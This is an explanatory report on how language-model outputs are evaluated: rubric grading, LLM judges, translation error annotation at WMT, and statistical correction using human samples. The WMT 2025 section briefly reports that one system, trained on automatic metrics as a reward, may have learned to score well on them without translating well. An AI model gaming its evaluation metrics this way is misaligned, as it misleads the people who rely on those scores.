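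The yes-or-no criteria also cost more than ratings. People still had to decide for themselves whether a text was, for example, readable, so the criteria were not detailed rules. The format also lost differences of degree, and two of the five people who used it wanted intermediate answers such as "partly true". GPT-4 ranked first under all four scoring methods, but the order of the other models varied, so the cheapest method would not always have produced the same ranking as a more expensive one.

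### Automating overall judgement

RAND gave human and model graders the same rubric, so its comparison doesn't show whether rules save money. To find that out, an evaluator would have to compare rule-based grading with a language model that makes overall judgements without a detailed rubric, an option that has been cheap for years.

Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts, is an early example. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model and rate how strongly it preferred one of them. The judge saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgements. Evaluating a model cost about $20, or 2 cents per judgement, the same as the rule-based label in the invented case.

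Across 20 models, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.93 with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. The judge therefore reproduced the models' overall order well, although this doesn't show that it judged each pair correctly.

Automated overall judgement also has a lower fixed cost, because nobody has to write a rubric for each prompt. If the team in the invented case skips the rubric and spends $5,000 on validating an overall judge, it breaks even after about 840 labels, during the second run. Replacing the prompts can also be cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that using a language model to find suitable prompts among 200,000 from users costs about $500, or $45 with a cheaper model. By contrast, they report that GPQA, a set of about 500 expert multiple-choice questions, cost over $120,000 to create.

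Automation saves even more on long professional tasks. For GDPval's main results, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks, and three experts compared each output with a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so the experts' time would cost at least $94,000 per model at the same average wage.

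Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make these comparisons. They count a preference for the model's output as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's as 0. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts, so even the experts often disagreed. For comparison, two graders who chose at random and never declared a tie would agree about half the time.

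The grader agreed less with experts when judging work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it favoured outputs like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access or could run only Python code. They recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

Newer automated judges may do better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and human experts compared pairs of AI-generated research reports. The model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The test included only 10 pairs and 50 human judgements, so the model's true rate of agreement could be much lower or higher.

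Rules can make grading more expensive when a language model is the judge. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times, so the judge makes 6,375 decisions per model tested, compared with 500 if it gave each answer one overall verdict. Artificial Analysis's published cost per task for this test excludes grading, so readers can't tell how much the extra decisions cost.

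For the extra money, a team gets more consistent labels. Experts agreed on 99.8% of the criteria in the MKA validation study, and the language-model judge agreed with them on 96.2%. Both figures are far above GDPval's, but Singh and colleagues mostly tested factual criteria that stated the expected value or the permitted margin of error, while GDPval's experts also considered style, formatting and relevance.

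## Error marking with a personal score in machine translation

Factual criteria are fairly easy to agree on, but a translation can get every fact right and still read badly. Machine translation researchers have moved from overall scores to explicit rules, and then to a method in which the same rater uses both. Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which evaluates systems every year.

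### Direct assessment

At WMT's first two evaluations, in 2006 and 2007, raters gave translations separate scores for meaning and fluency. From 2008 they ranked competing translations instead, which took less effort and improved agreement. Direct assessment replaced ranking in 2017, as Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) recount in *Error Span Annotation*. In this method, the rater reads a segment, usually a sentence or paragraph, and gives its translation a score from 0 to 100. A system's score is the average over its segments.

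Suppose a German notice says that a doctor's surgery is closed on Monday and patients should call on Tuesday morning. A system translates it as "The surgery is close on Monday, please call on Tuesday evening." One rater gives the translation 80 because it reads well apart from a small slip. Another gives it 40 because patients would call at the wrong time. The average is 60, and neither score shows what was wrong.

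Direct assessment is quick, and raters need to know both languages but need no special training. But the scores tend to reflect fluency more than accuracy, and they vary so much that evaluators need many of them for each system. In 2022 WMT added descriptions to the scale, which improved agreement but still left no record of the errors.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a trained rater marks the exact words that are wrong and gives each error a type and a severity. A formula then produces the score:

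score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

In the surgery example, "evening" is a mistranslation that changes the meaning, so it counts as a major error. "Close" is a minor grammatical error. The score is −5 − 1 = −6, where a perfect translation scores 0. The weights are fixed, but the rater still has to judge severity, and a stricter rater who called both errors major would give −10. The marks are more specific than ABC-Eval's behaviour labels because they show where each error is in the text.

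Trained MQM raters can cost twice as much as other bilingual raters and take longer, so Kocmi and colleagues estimate that a segment can cost up to ten times as much to annotate with MQM as with direct assessment.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested whether the extra work changes the results. In the largest MQM study to that point, professional translators who could see the whole document around each segment marked errors in the output of the top systems from WMT's 2020 evaluation, in two language pairs. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks. The professionals also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

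Some automatic metrics, programs that score translations, outperformed the crowd workers. This made crowd scores a poor standard for validating metrics, and WMT began using MQM for this purpose the same year. But the professionals differed from the crowd workers in expertise as well as method, so the change in ranking alone doesn't show how much error marking contributed.

Crowd ratings had also supported a claim that machines translated as well as people. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines the 2018 evaluation behind that claim, in which direct assessment found no significant difference between a system and a professional translator. The bilingual crowd workers saw sentences in isolation, so they could not notice errors that only the surrounding text reveals, such as a pronoun of the wrong gender.

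### Error Span Annotation

Kocmi and colleagues wanted a method that translators without MQM training could use. Error Span Annotation keeps MQM's error marks but drops its error types and scoring formula. The rater first marks every error as major or minor, with a special tag for missing content, and then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100 while looking at the marks. In the surgery example, the rater who would have given 80 now has to look for errors first, and might give 45 after marking "evening" as major.

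The final score is still a personal judgement. In one of the study's examples, a German translation of a remark about transplanting collards, kale and chard mistranslated "chard" as "lard", and the rater gave it 17. In another, the translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a German verb for entering data, and the rater gave it 70.

In the second example, correcting the wrong verb also meant changing its auxiliary, so the rater marked two places, and the MQM formula would count one mistake twice. Fixed weights also penalise length. If the surgery notice appeared twice in one segment with the same errors, its MQM score would fall from −6 to −12, although the translation would be no worse. A rater who gives an overall score can allow for both problems.

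Kocmi and colleagues compared the methods on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human translator. Two groups, one of eight bilingual raters and one of ten translators, used Error Span Annotation. Ten raters experienced in MQM used that method. The reference ranking came from an earlier, careful MQM evaluation of the same translations, so the comparison should have favoured MQM.

| Measure | Error Span Annotation | MQM |
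|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Pairs of systems in the reference order | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Correlation between two groups of raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Correlation when raters repeated the work | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The MQM raters also earned twice as much per hour, so Error Span Annotation cost about a third as much per segment (34 / (2 × 49) = 0.35). Both methods put 74 of the 78 system pairs in the same order as the reference ranking. Direct assessment did clearly worse, and it placed the human translation in the second-best group, although the translation was first in the reference ranking. The researchers had no times for direct assessment, so the study doesn't show how much the better ranking costs compared with a plain score.

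The evidence on agreement is weaker. The two Error Span Annotation groups used the same interface, but the MQM group's results were compared with the earlier evaluation, which used a different interface and whose raters marked over six times as many errors. When the raters repeated their work after two months, one of the two correlations favoured Error Span Annotation, as the table shows, but the other favoured MQM (0.207 against 0.149). The paper's text still describes Error Span Annotation as better on every measure. The marks were also unstable, as only about 30% of the errors that MQM raters marked overlapped with errors they had marked before.

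The researchers tested both methods by replacing parts of some translations with random words, turning "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Raters using Error Span Annotation marked these errors 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM. But their personal scores were lower for the damaged version than for the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM. The raters apparently lowered their scores for errors they had noticed but not marked. Their personal scores also ranked the systems more accurately than scores calculated from their marks with the MQM formula.

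None of the methods is reliable for a single segment, as their scores correlated only weakly with the reference (Kendall's tau between 0.19 and 0.25). The rankings depend on pooling many judgements, as with the lawyers' preferences in JudgmentBench.

### Who marks the errors

The choice of rater can matter more than the method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) had two new groups evaluate English–Russian translations that seven leading systems and a human had produced for WMT's 2024 evaluation. In-house evaluators with a high level of English used Error Span Annotation, much as WMT's raters had. Thirteen professional translators used a new method, RATE, which has about ten error types, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

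The last two columns of the table show how many statistically distinct groups the eight sets of translations fell into. Eight groups would mean that the raters distinguished every set from the others.

| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Groups, by personal score | Groups, by error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 | 5 |
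| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 | 8 |

The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters with nearly the same method, although their guidelines included extra examples. The translators found still more, but their expertise, time and method all differed, so any of these could explain the increase. An evaluation that distinguishes more systems doesn't necessarily rank them correctly.

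Error marks and personal scores can rank translations differently even when the same raters give both. The human translation came first on the translators' scores, averaged over accuracy and fluency, just ahead of the system Dubformer (83.94 against 83.87), but third on error points, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken people in accuracy but not yet in fluency. A formula that gives five points to each serious error and one to each slightly awkward phrase will tend to hide that difference.

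Showing raters more of the text seems to matter less. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), evaluations of whole documents and of separate segments ranked the systems in nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.895). Context is still useful, since an error that depends on it can be serious without changing the ranking.

### The 2025 evaluation

WMT used Error Span Annotation for 14 of the 16 language pairs in its 2025 evaluation and MQM for the other two. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. The organisers note that these translations contained errors, and that the raters' tastes may also have affected the results.

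Automatic metrics ranked the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair, but people usually placed it lower. Its developers had used similar metrics as a reward in training, which may explain the gap. The system may have learned to produce whatever scores well on those metrics, as can happen with models trained on automatic checkers.

The human marks had faults too. A translation researcher who re-examined some of the Serbian output found nonexistent words that raters had left unmarked and correct passages that they had marked as errors. Some translations used the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Raters all marked every word of these as wrong but gave them scores from 10 to 90. They had no rule for how much the wrong alphabet should affect the score.

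Error marking also gives no credit for what a translator does well. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, and the organisers suggest that a translation without technical errors can score well even if it loses the author's voice. While re-annotating 40 of the Serbian documents, the researcher therefore also marked "rewards", passages that departed from the wording of the source but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Rewards made up 5.7% of the words from GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, which was the highest share and compares with about 4.2% for the human translation. GemTrans also made many grammatical errors, but it came just behind the top three when the researcher counted rewards as well as errors. This was one person's judgement on a small sample, but it shows that a list of errors can undervalue a translation that takes risks.

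### Side-by-side marking in 2026

For 2026, WMT adopted Contrastive ESA, a version in which raters see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each and give each a score. Written descriptions now explain the scale. For instance, a score of 45 to 60 means that a translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Like pairwise comparison, this side-by-side method is faster than rating translations separately, but it still produces an absolute score for each one.

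*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared showing raters one translation at a time with showing three at once, using English–Japanese translations by nine systems and a human. Showing three cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from less careful marking. A strong translation on the screen also slightly lowered the scores of the others, an effect WMT can limit by varying which systems appear together.

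WMT also attached instructions to each text and told participants that ignoring them would count as an error. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the human ratings that WMT released, which contain 561,481 marked errors, about 49% of them major. Translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score, but they covered only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis, and raters did not score every system on the same texts.

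The ranking also depended on how Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores. Their own entry came 13th of 44 when every segment counted equally and 20th when every document did. Raters scored each spoken document as a single segment, while some software documents had dozens, so speech made up 20% of the entry's segments but 66% of its documents. The entry also translated speech worst. Human translations that started from a machine's draft rose from eighth place to second under the same change.

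The entry by Kanojia and colleagues shows a risk of replacing human raters with a program. They had seven models translate each document and chose among the results mainly with an automatic metric. Human raters scored the chosen translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro within about 2 points of the six strongest systems. They scored those from a smaller open model 14 to 17 points below the same systems on the same segments, although the metric had rated these translations highly.

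### Whether enough errors remain

Error marking would no longer distinguish between systems if they made almost no errors, which is close to happening on easier material. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that the best systems have mostly "solved" an older test set, WMT24++, but that the 2026 texts are much harder.

Errors are still common on those harder texts. In the 2026 data, raters marked an average of 1.22 errors per segment, 0.30 of them major, in translations that people wrote from scratch. Kanojia and colleagues' entry averaged 1.58, with 0.55 major. Its average was 0.57 for software but 3.16 for speech, where systems worked from automatic transcripts of videos. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest systems, scored an average of 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

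These counts depend partly on the rater and the time spent, as the English–Russian results showed. A hurried rater may find almost nothing to mark in a text where a professional with six minutes finds several errors. An evaluator should therefore check whether better raters still find differences before concluding that a benchmark is too easy.

### Open-ended answers

Raters can also mark errors in other kinds of text. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compares how well language models and people do this across several tasks, including translation. But translation suits this method better than most chatbot answers do, because the source text determines what the output should say.

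Omissions are easier to mark in a translation than in a chatbot's answer, because the rater has a source text to compare it with. If a leaflet warns against putting ice on a burn and the translation leaves this out, any careful bilingual reader can see the omission. If a chatbot's advice on burns leaves out the same warning, raters will notice only if they know it belongs there, and they may disagree about whether a short answer needs it. A rubric like HealthBench's can partly replace the source by listing what the answer should contain. False statements are also harder to mark without a source, since the rater has to research them. Summaries are closer to translation, because the rater can check them against the original document.

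Error points would also work badly as the only score for open-ended answers. Translations of the same text are usually similar in length, but a chatbot can avoid errors by saying very little. The one-word answer "config", which passed IFBench's checker, gives a rater almost nothing to mark. Error points also leave out strengths, such as an original argument, which are much of what makes an essay or a piece of advice good. A personal score can penalise an answer that says too little and reward strengths, so it is more important for open-ended answers than for translation.

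The order of the two steps, marking errors and then scoring, should carry over more easily. A rater who has just marked a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer is less likely to give it a high score for its style. Evaluators could test this with planted errors, as in the English–German study. They could change the dose in some answers, then record how often raters mark the change and how far their scores fall.

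## Rules for every response, human reading for some

Translators who use Error Span Annotation read every segment they score. Most benchmark evaluators can't afford to pay people to read thousands of responses from every model, so they often apply rules to all the responses and have people read only some.

Suppose a rail company is testing a language model that answers complaints about delayed trains. The company wants to know how many of the model's replies its experienced staff would send unchanged. Its rules require each reply to have at most 150 words, include the case number, greet the passenger by name and state whether a refund is due. The company also wants a suitable apology and a professional tone. The model has written 10,000 replies, far more than the staff can read.

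### Dividing the criteria

The company can divide its criteria by how much interpretation they need. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber AI Solutions that does this when checking conversations people write as data for language models. A language model splits the writers' instructions into single rules and sorts them into three kinds. A program checks formatting rules, such as word limits. A fast model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks simple wording rules, such as whether the first message includes a greeting. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro checks subjective rules, such as whether the tone is professional, and gives a short reason before each verdict.

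To test the system, the researchers used OpenAI models to generate conversations that followed 20 rules, then to change each conversation so that it broke exactly one rule. In the table, low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed violations.

| Kind of rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple wording | 0.908 | 0.824 | 0.864 |
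| Subjective | 0.402 | 0.876 | 0.551 |

The system found most violations of the subjective rules, but about three in five of its reports were false alarms. Precision would probably be higher on conversations with more violations, because here nearly every rule could produce a false alarm. A language model also supplied the reference labels for the wording and subjective rules, so the low precision partly reflects differences in how the two models labelled professional tone.

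When Gemini 3 Pro judged all 20 rules in one request, its F1 on subjective rules rose to 0.612, possibly because tone depends on the whole conversation and is hard to capture with one rule in isolation. But its F1 on formatting rules was only 0.756, and a check took 37 seconds instead of 2. It therefore makes sense to leave formatting to programs and group only the subjective rules.

In a month of real use, writers accepted and corrected 82% of the reported errors across all three kinds of rule. The company was also improving the writing interface at the time. Malreddy and colleagues present the reports as suggestions that writers can dismiss, because so many reports about subjective rules are wrong.

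The rail company can similarly use a program to count the words and look for the case number, and a language-model judge to check the greeting and the refund decision. A reply passes if it meets all four criteria. A second judge considers the apology and tone together. It can't fail a reply, only flag it as one that a person may need to read.

### Correcting the average with a random sample

The rules pass 70% of the 10,000 replies. To compare this with the staff's own standard, the company draws a separate random sample of 400 replies by the same model. Staff read each one and decide whether they would send it.

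| | Staff would send it | Staff would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules pass it | 236 (59%) | 48 (12%) | 284 (71%) |
| Rules fail it | 12 (3%) | 104 (26%) | 116 (29%) |
| Total | 248 (62%) | 152 (38%) | 400 |

The 48 replies that met the rules but were failed by staff might include cold or evasive apologies, and the 12 that staff passed even though they broke the rules might include a good reply of 153 words.

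Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the two sets of labels:

estimate = mean rule label on all responses + mean of (human label − rule label) on the sample

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, this gives 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.71) = 0.61, so staff would send about 61% of the replies. The estimate is below the 62% in the sample because the rules passed 71% of the sample but 70% of the larger set, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly better replies.

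Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of such an estimate. For pass-or-fail labels, it is equivalent to:

variance = r(1 − r) / N + (a + b − (a − b)²) / n

Here r is the rules' pass rate on the N responses without human labels, n is the size of the human sample, and a and b are the shares of the sample that only the rules and only the people passed. In the example:

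0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + (0.12 + 0.03 − 0.09²) / 400 = 0.000021 + 0.000355 = 0.000376

The square root is the standard error, about 1.9 percentage points. With the 400 human labels alone, the standard error would be the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 / 400, or 2.4 points. The company would need about 630 human labels to reach 1.9 points without the rules.

The rules alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of only 0.5 points, but that estimate is about 9 points too high. Labelling more replies by rule wouldn't correct this bias, and it would add little precision to the corrected estimate. Applying the rules to 100,000 replies instead of 10,000 would leave the corrected estimate's standard error at about 1.9 points, because most of it comes from the human sample.

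Rules therefore save less money than the earlier break-even calculation suggested, since it assumed each rule-based label would replace a human one. Here, 10,400 rule-based labels replace about 230 human ones. At $6 for a human label and 2 cents for a rule-based one, the net saving is about $1,200 per model, so the company would have to test about 17 models to recover $20,000 spent on writing and validating the rules.

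A refinement of the method gives the rule labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. The best weight in the example is about 0.7, which makes the estimate 0.62 + 0.7 × (0.70 − 0.71), or 61.3%. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, the same as the company would get from about 720 human labels alone.

The company could instead correct for the rules' error rates. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference. By their formula, the correction would give a standard error of 2.7 points in the example, which is larger than the standard error from using the 400 human labels alone.

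### The limit on savings

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many human labels such methods can save. They considered every method that gives an unbiased estimate from randomly sampled pass-or-fail labels. The labels of a judge (or a set of rules) can make the human sample worth at most this many times its actual size:

1 / (1 − correlation²)

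In the rail example, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones is 0.68, so the limit is about 1.86. The 400 human labels can therefore be worth at most about 740, even if the rules label millions of replies.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge's labels match the human ones no more often than the evaluated model passes. This condition doesn't hold in the example, where the rules match the staff on 85% of replies and the model passes on about 62%. But suppose staff would send 90% of a newer model's replies, and the rules still match the staff on 85%. A rule that passed every reply would then match the staff more often than the company's rules do, and the company could at best halve the number of human labels it needs.

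The limit therefore matters most for the strongest models. In tests on two benchmarks, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Evaluators may save more on tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

High agreement between rules and staff doesn't guarantee that the rules will save any human labelling. If staff and rules each pass 90% of replies, but the rules fail replies at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The rule labels would have the right pass rate but would contain no information about which replies the staff would pass.

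The company also needs a new human sample for each model, because the rules may score one model too high and another too low. If two models' estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 1.9 points, the estimates must differ by more than 5 points before the company can be reasonably confident which model is better.

### Choosing responses for close reading

An accurate average doesn't tell the company what is wrong with the replies or the rules. For that, people have to read some replies closely, and three kinds are especially useful:

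- **A random share.** These replies can reveal faults that nobody expected. The 400 replies in the human sample already serve this purpose.
- **Borderline cases.** A reply might miss one criterion by a few words, or get different labels when the same judge reads it twice.
- **Conflicts.** The rules might pass a reply whose tone the second judge flags, or two judges might disagree about whether it states the refund decision.

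Borderline cases and conflicts are more likely than random ones to expose an unclear rule, but people who read only those cases will miss any fault that every judge overlooks. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had language models judge pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena that users had already voted on. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the user in 15.8% of the comparisons where none of the judges declared a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Some of those users may have made unusual choices, but a team that read only the cases where judges disagreed with each other would have missed all of these comparisons.

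The reader should decide whether to send the reply before seeing any rule labels, since those could influence the decision. They then mark the words that led to the decision and note how serious any fault is. Finally, they compare their decision with the labels and record the reason for any difference.

| Reason for the difference | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The program or judge misapplied a rule | Correct the program or the judge's instructions |
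| The reply has a fault that no criterion covers | Add a criterion |
| The reply breaks a rule but is still good | Relax the rule or add an exception |
| Careful readers could reasonably disagree | Keep each reader's label and report the split |

These notes can recover some of the nuance that the rules lose. But the verdicts on replies chosen for close reading must not go straight into the average. Suppose the tone judge flags 10% of all replies, and staff read 200 flagged replies and 200 others, each chosen at random within its group. They would send 52 of the flagged replies (26%) and 130 of the others (65%). The unweighted average is 182 out of 400, or 45.5%, which is far too low because half of the replies they read were flagged. Weighting each group by its share of all replies gives the right answer:

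(0.10 × 26%) + (0.90 × 65%) = 61.1%

The same problem would affect the correction in prediction-powered inference, whose standard form assumes that evaluators choose the human sample independently of both kinds of label. Weighting works only if every reply had some chance of selection and the evaluators know that chance. If staff had read only flagged replies, evaluators could not use weights to estimate how many of the others staff would send.

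A team may also want to use early results to decide what people read next, for instance by collecting more human votes on models that seem close. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier votes, but newer versions allow one that does. Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving out the cases on which a judge is unsure can bias the scores if the judge is unsure more often about good models than bad ones, or vice versa.

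### Criteria that change during grading

Close reading can also change the reader's own standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine people who used language models in their work tried the tool EvalGen. EvalGen uses a language model to suggest criteria, which the user can edit, and to write several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a language-model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match the user's marks and reports how closely they agree.

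Some participants refined their criteria as they graded more outputs and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They conclude that people cannot settle all their criteria before seeing any outputs, because some criteria depend on what the model produces. The study was small and qualitative, so it does not show how often this happens or how much it changes scores.

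In the rail example, a reader might at first accept replies that blame a delay on "operational issues". After seeing the phrase 30 times, they might decide it is evasive and that a reply should name the actual cause. The early labels would follow a more lenient standard than the later ones, and their average would describe neither standard.

The company can reduce this problem by having staff read a practice batch, revise the criteria until they stop changing much, and only then label a fresh random sample. Without a fresh sample, staff could keep adjusting the rules until they fit the replies they had already read. If the company then used those same 400 replies to correct the score, the rules would look more accurate than they are on the other 10,000, and the correction would be too small.

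Criteria may still change when a new model makes a new kind of mistake. If the company has saved older models' replies, it can apply the revised rules to 10,000 of them for about $200, at 2 cents each. If the staff's standard has changed too, they have to relabel each model's sample of 400 replies, which costs $2,400 per model at $6 a reply. Until they do, the scores of old and new models are not comparable.

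### Deciding when a judge may replace a person

Teams often justify using a language-model judge by reporting its agreement with people, but it is hard to know how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that compares the judge with individual people instead. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items they have labelled.

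Suppose a language-model judge and three of the rail company's staff, Ana, Ben and Carla, label the same 100 replies. The test first compares Ana with the judge by checking, for each reply, whose label agrees better with Ben's and Carla's. Ana does better on 15 replies, the judge on 10, and they tie on the other 75. Ana is therefore ahead by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5 points.

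Because the judge is cheaper, the test allows it to be somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for a judge replacing experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowd workers. The judge wins against Ana if a significance test shows that her lead is smaller than the allowance. Her lead of 5 points is three standard errors below 20, so the judge wins. The evaluator repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla and adjusts for having run three tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

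On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed their test, but results varied between criteria within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, for example, models passed on questions about colour and struggled with questions about shape. A team should therefore test a judge on each criterion the judge will apply. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

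The test also requires the same group of people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, it increases disagreement by less than a set margin, which by default is a tenth of the disagreement among the people. For example, if the people's Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

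Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or 35%. With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95, or 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Every judge passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none did on the hate-speech dataset. Judges that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100.

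One of the datasets, a set of photographs, had correct answers that the researchers could use to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means little if the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random could pass once human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a smaller group with a different view. They suggest running the test separately for each group of raters on data like the DICES conversations, where Black and White raters could see the same exchange differently.

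The result also depends on which people the judge would replace. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowd workers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. The crowd workers' average scores were reliable, so random errors don't explain the difference. The rail company should therefore test a judge against its own complaint staff, because a judge that agrees with crowd workers may not predict whether those staff would send a reply.

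### Good rankings from poor labels

A judge that fails to match people on individual responses may still rank models well. Han and Kim compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of responses from nine models. The table shows how well each judge agreed with individual votes, and how many of the 36 pairs of models it ranked in the same order as the votes. Guessing would order about 18 pairs correctly.

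| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

The two best judges reproduced the ranking almost perfectly, even though they matched individual votes poorly. Each comparison had only one human vote, so some mismatches reflect the tastes of individual users. As with the lawyers' preferences in JudgmentBench, averaging removes much of this random variation but not a judge's consistent preference for the wrong models. Such a preference may explain GPT-6 Luna's poor result.

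A more extreme case comes from search engine research, where evaluators label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline that keeps a first set of human labels and calls every remaining document irrelevant. Its agreement with people was worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.34. Yet on some measures, the ranking of search systems based on its labels correlated at 0.70 with the ranking based on human labels.

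Automatic judges reproduce human rankings of models most easily when the models differ greatly. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared judges' rankings of 18 models with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. For most judges, agreement with the human ranking fell sharply on pairs of models with similar ratings. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose between two versions of the same model. They also found that a judge's accuracy on single comparisons did not reliably predict how well it ranked models.

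Fairly accurate labels can also produce a bad ranking of models. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B supply the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Its answers were 79% correct, but the resulting order of the ten best models was very different from the true one. They explain how this can happen with an example in which the questions are yes-or-no and every model gets right all the questions that the judge gets right. The models then differ only on questions where the judge is wrong, so each extra correct answer is marked as a mistake and the best model ranks last.

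An evaluator therefore needs to test labels at the level where they will be used. To rank models, the rail company should compare the rules' ranking with one based on human labels, including for models of similar quality. To decide which replies to send automatically, it has to check individual labels, because prediction-powered inference corrects only the average score. In the sample, staff would have refused to send 48 of the 284 replies that the rules passed, or about one in six.
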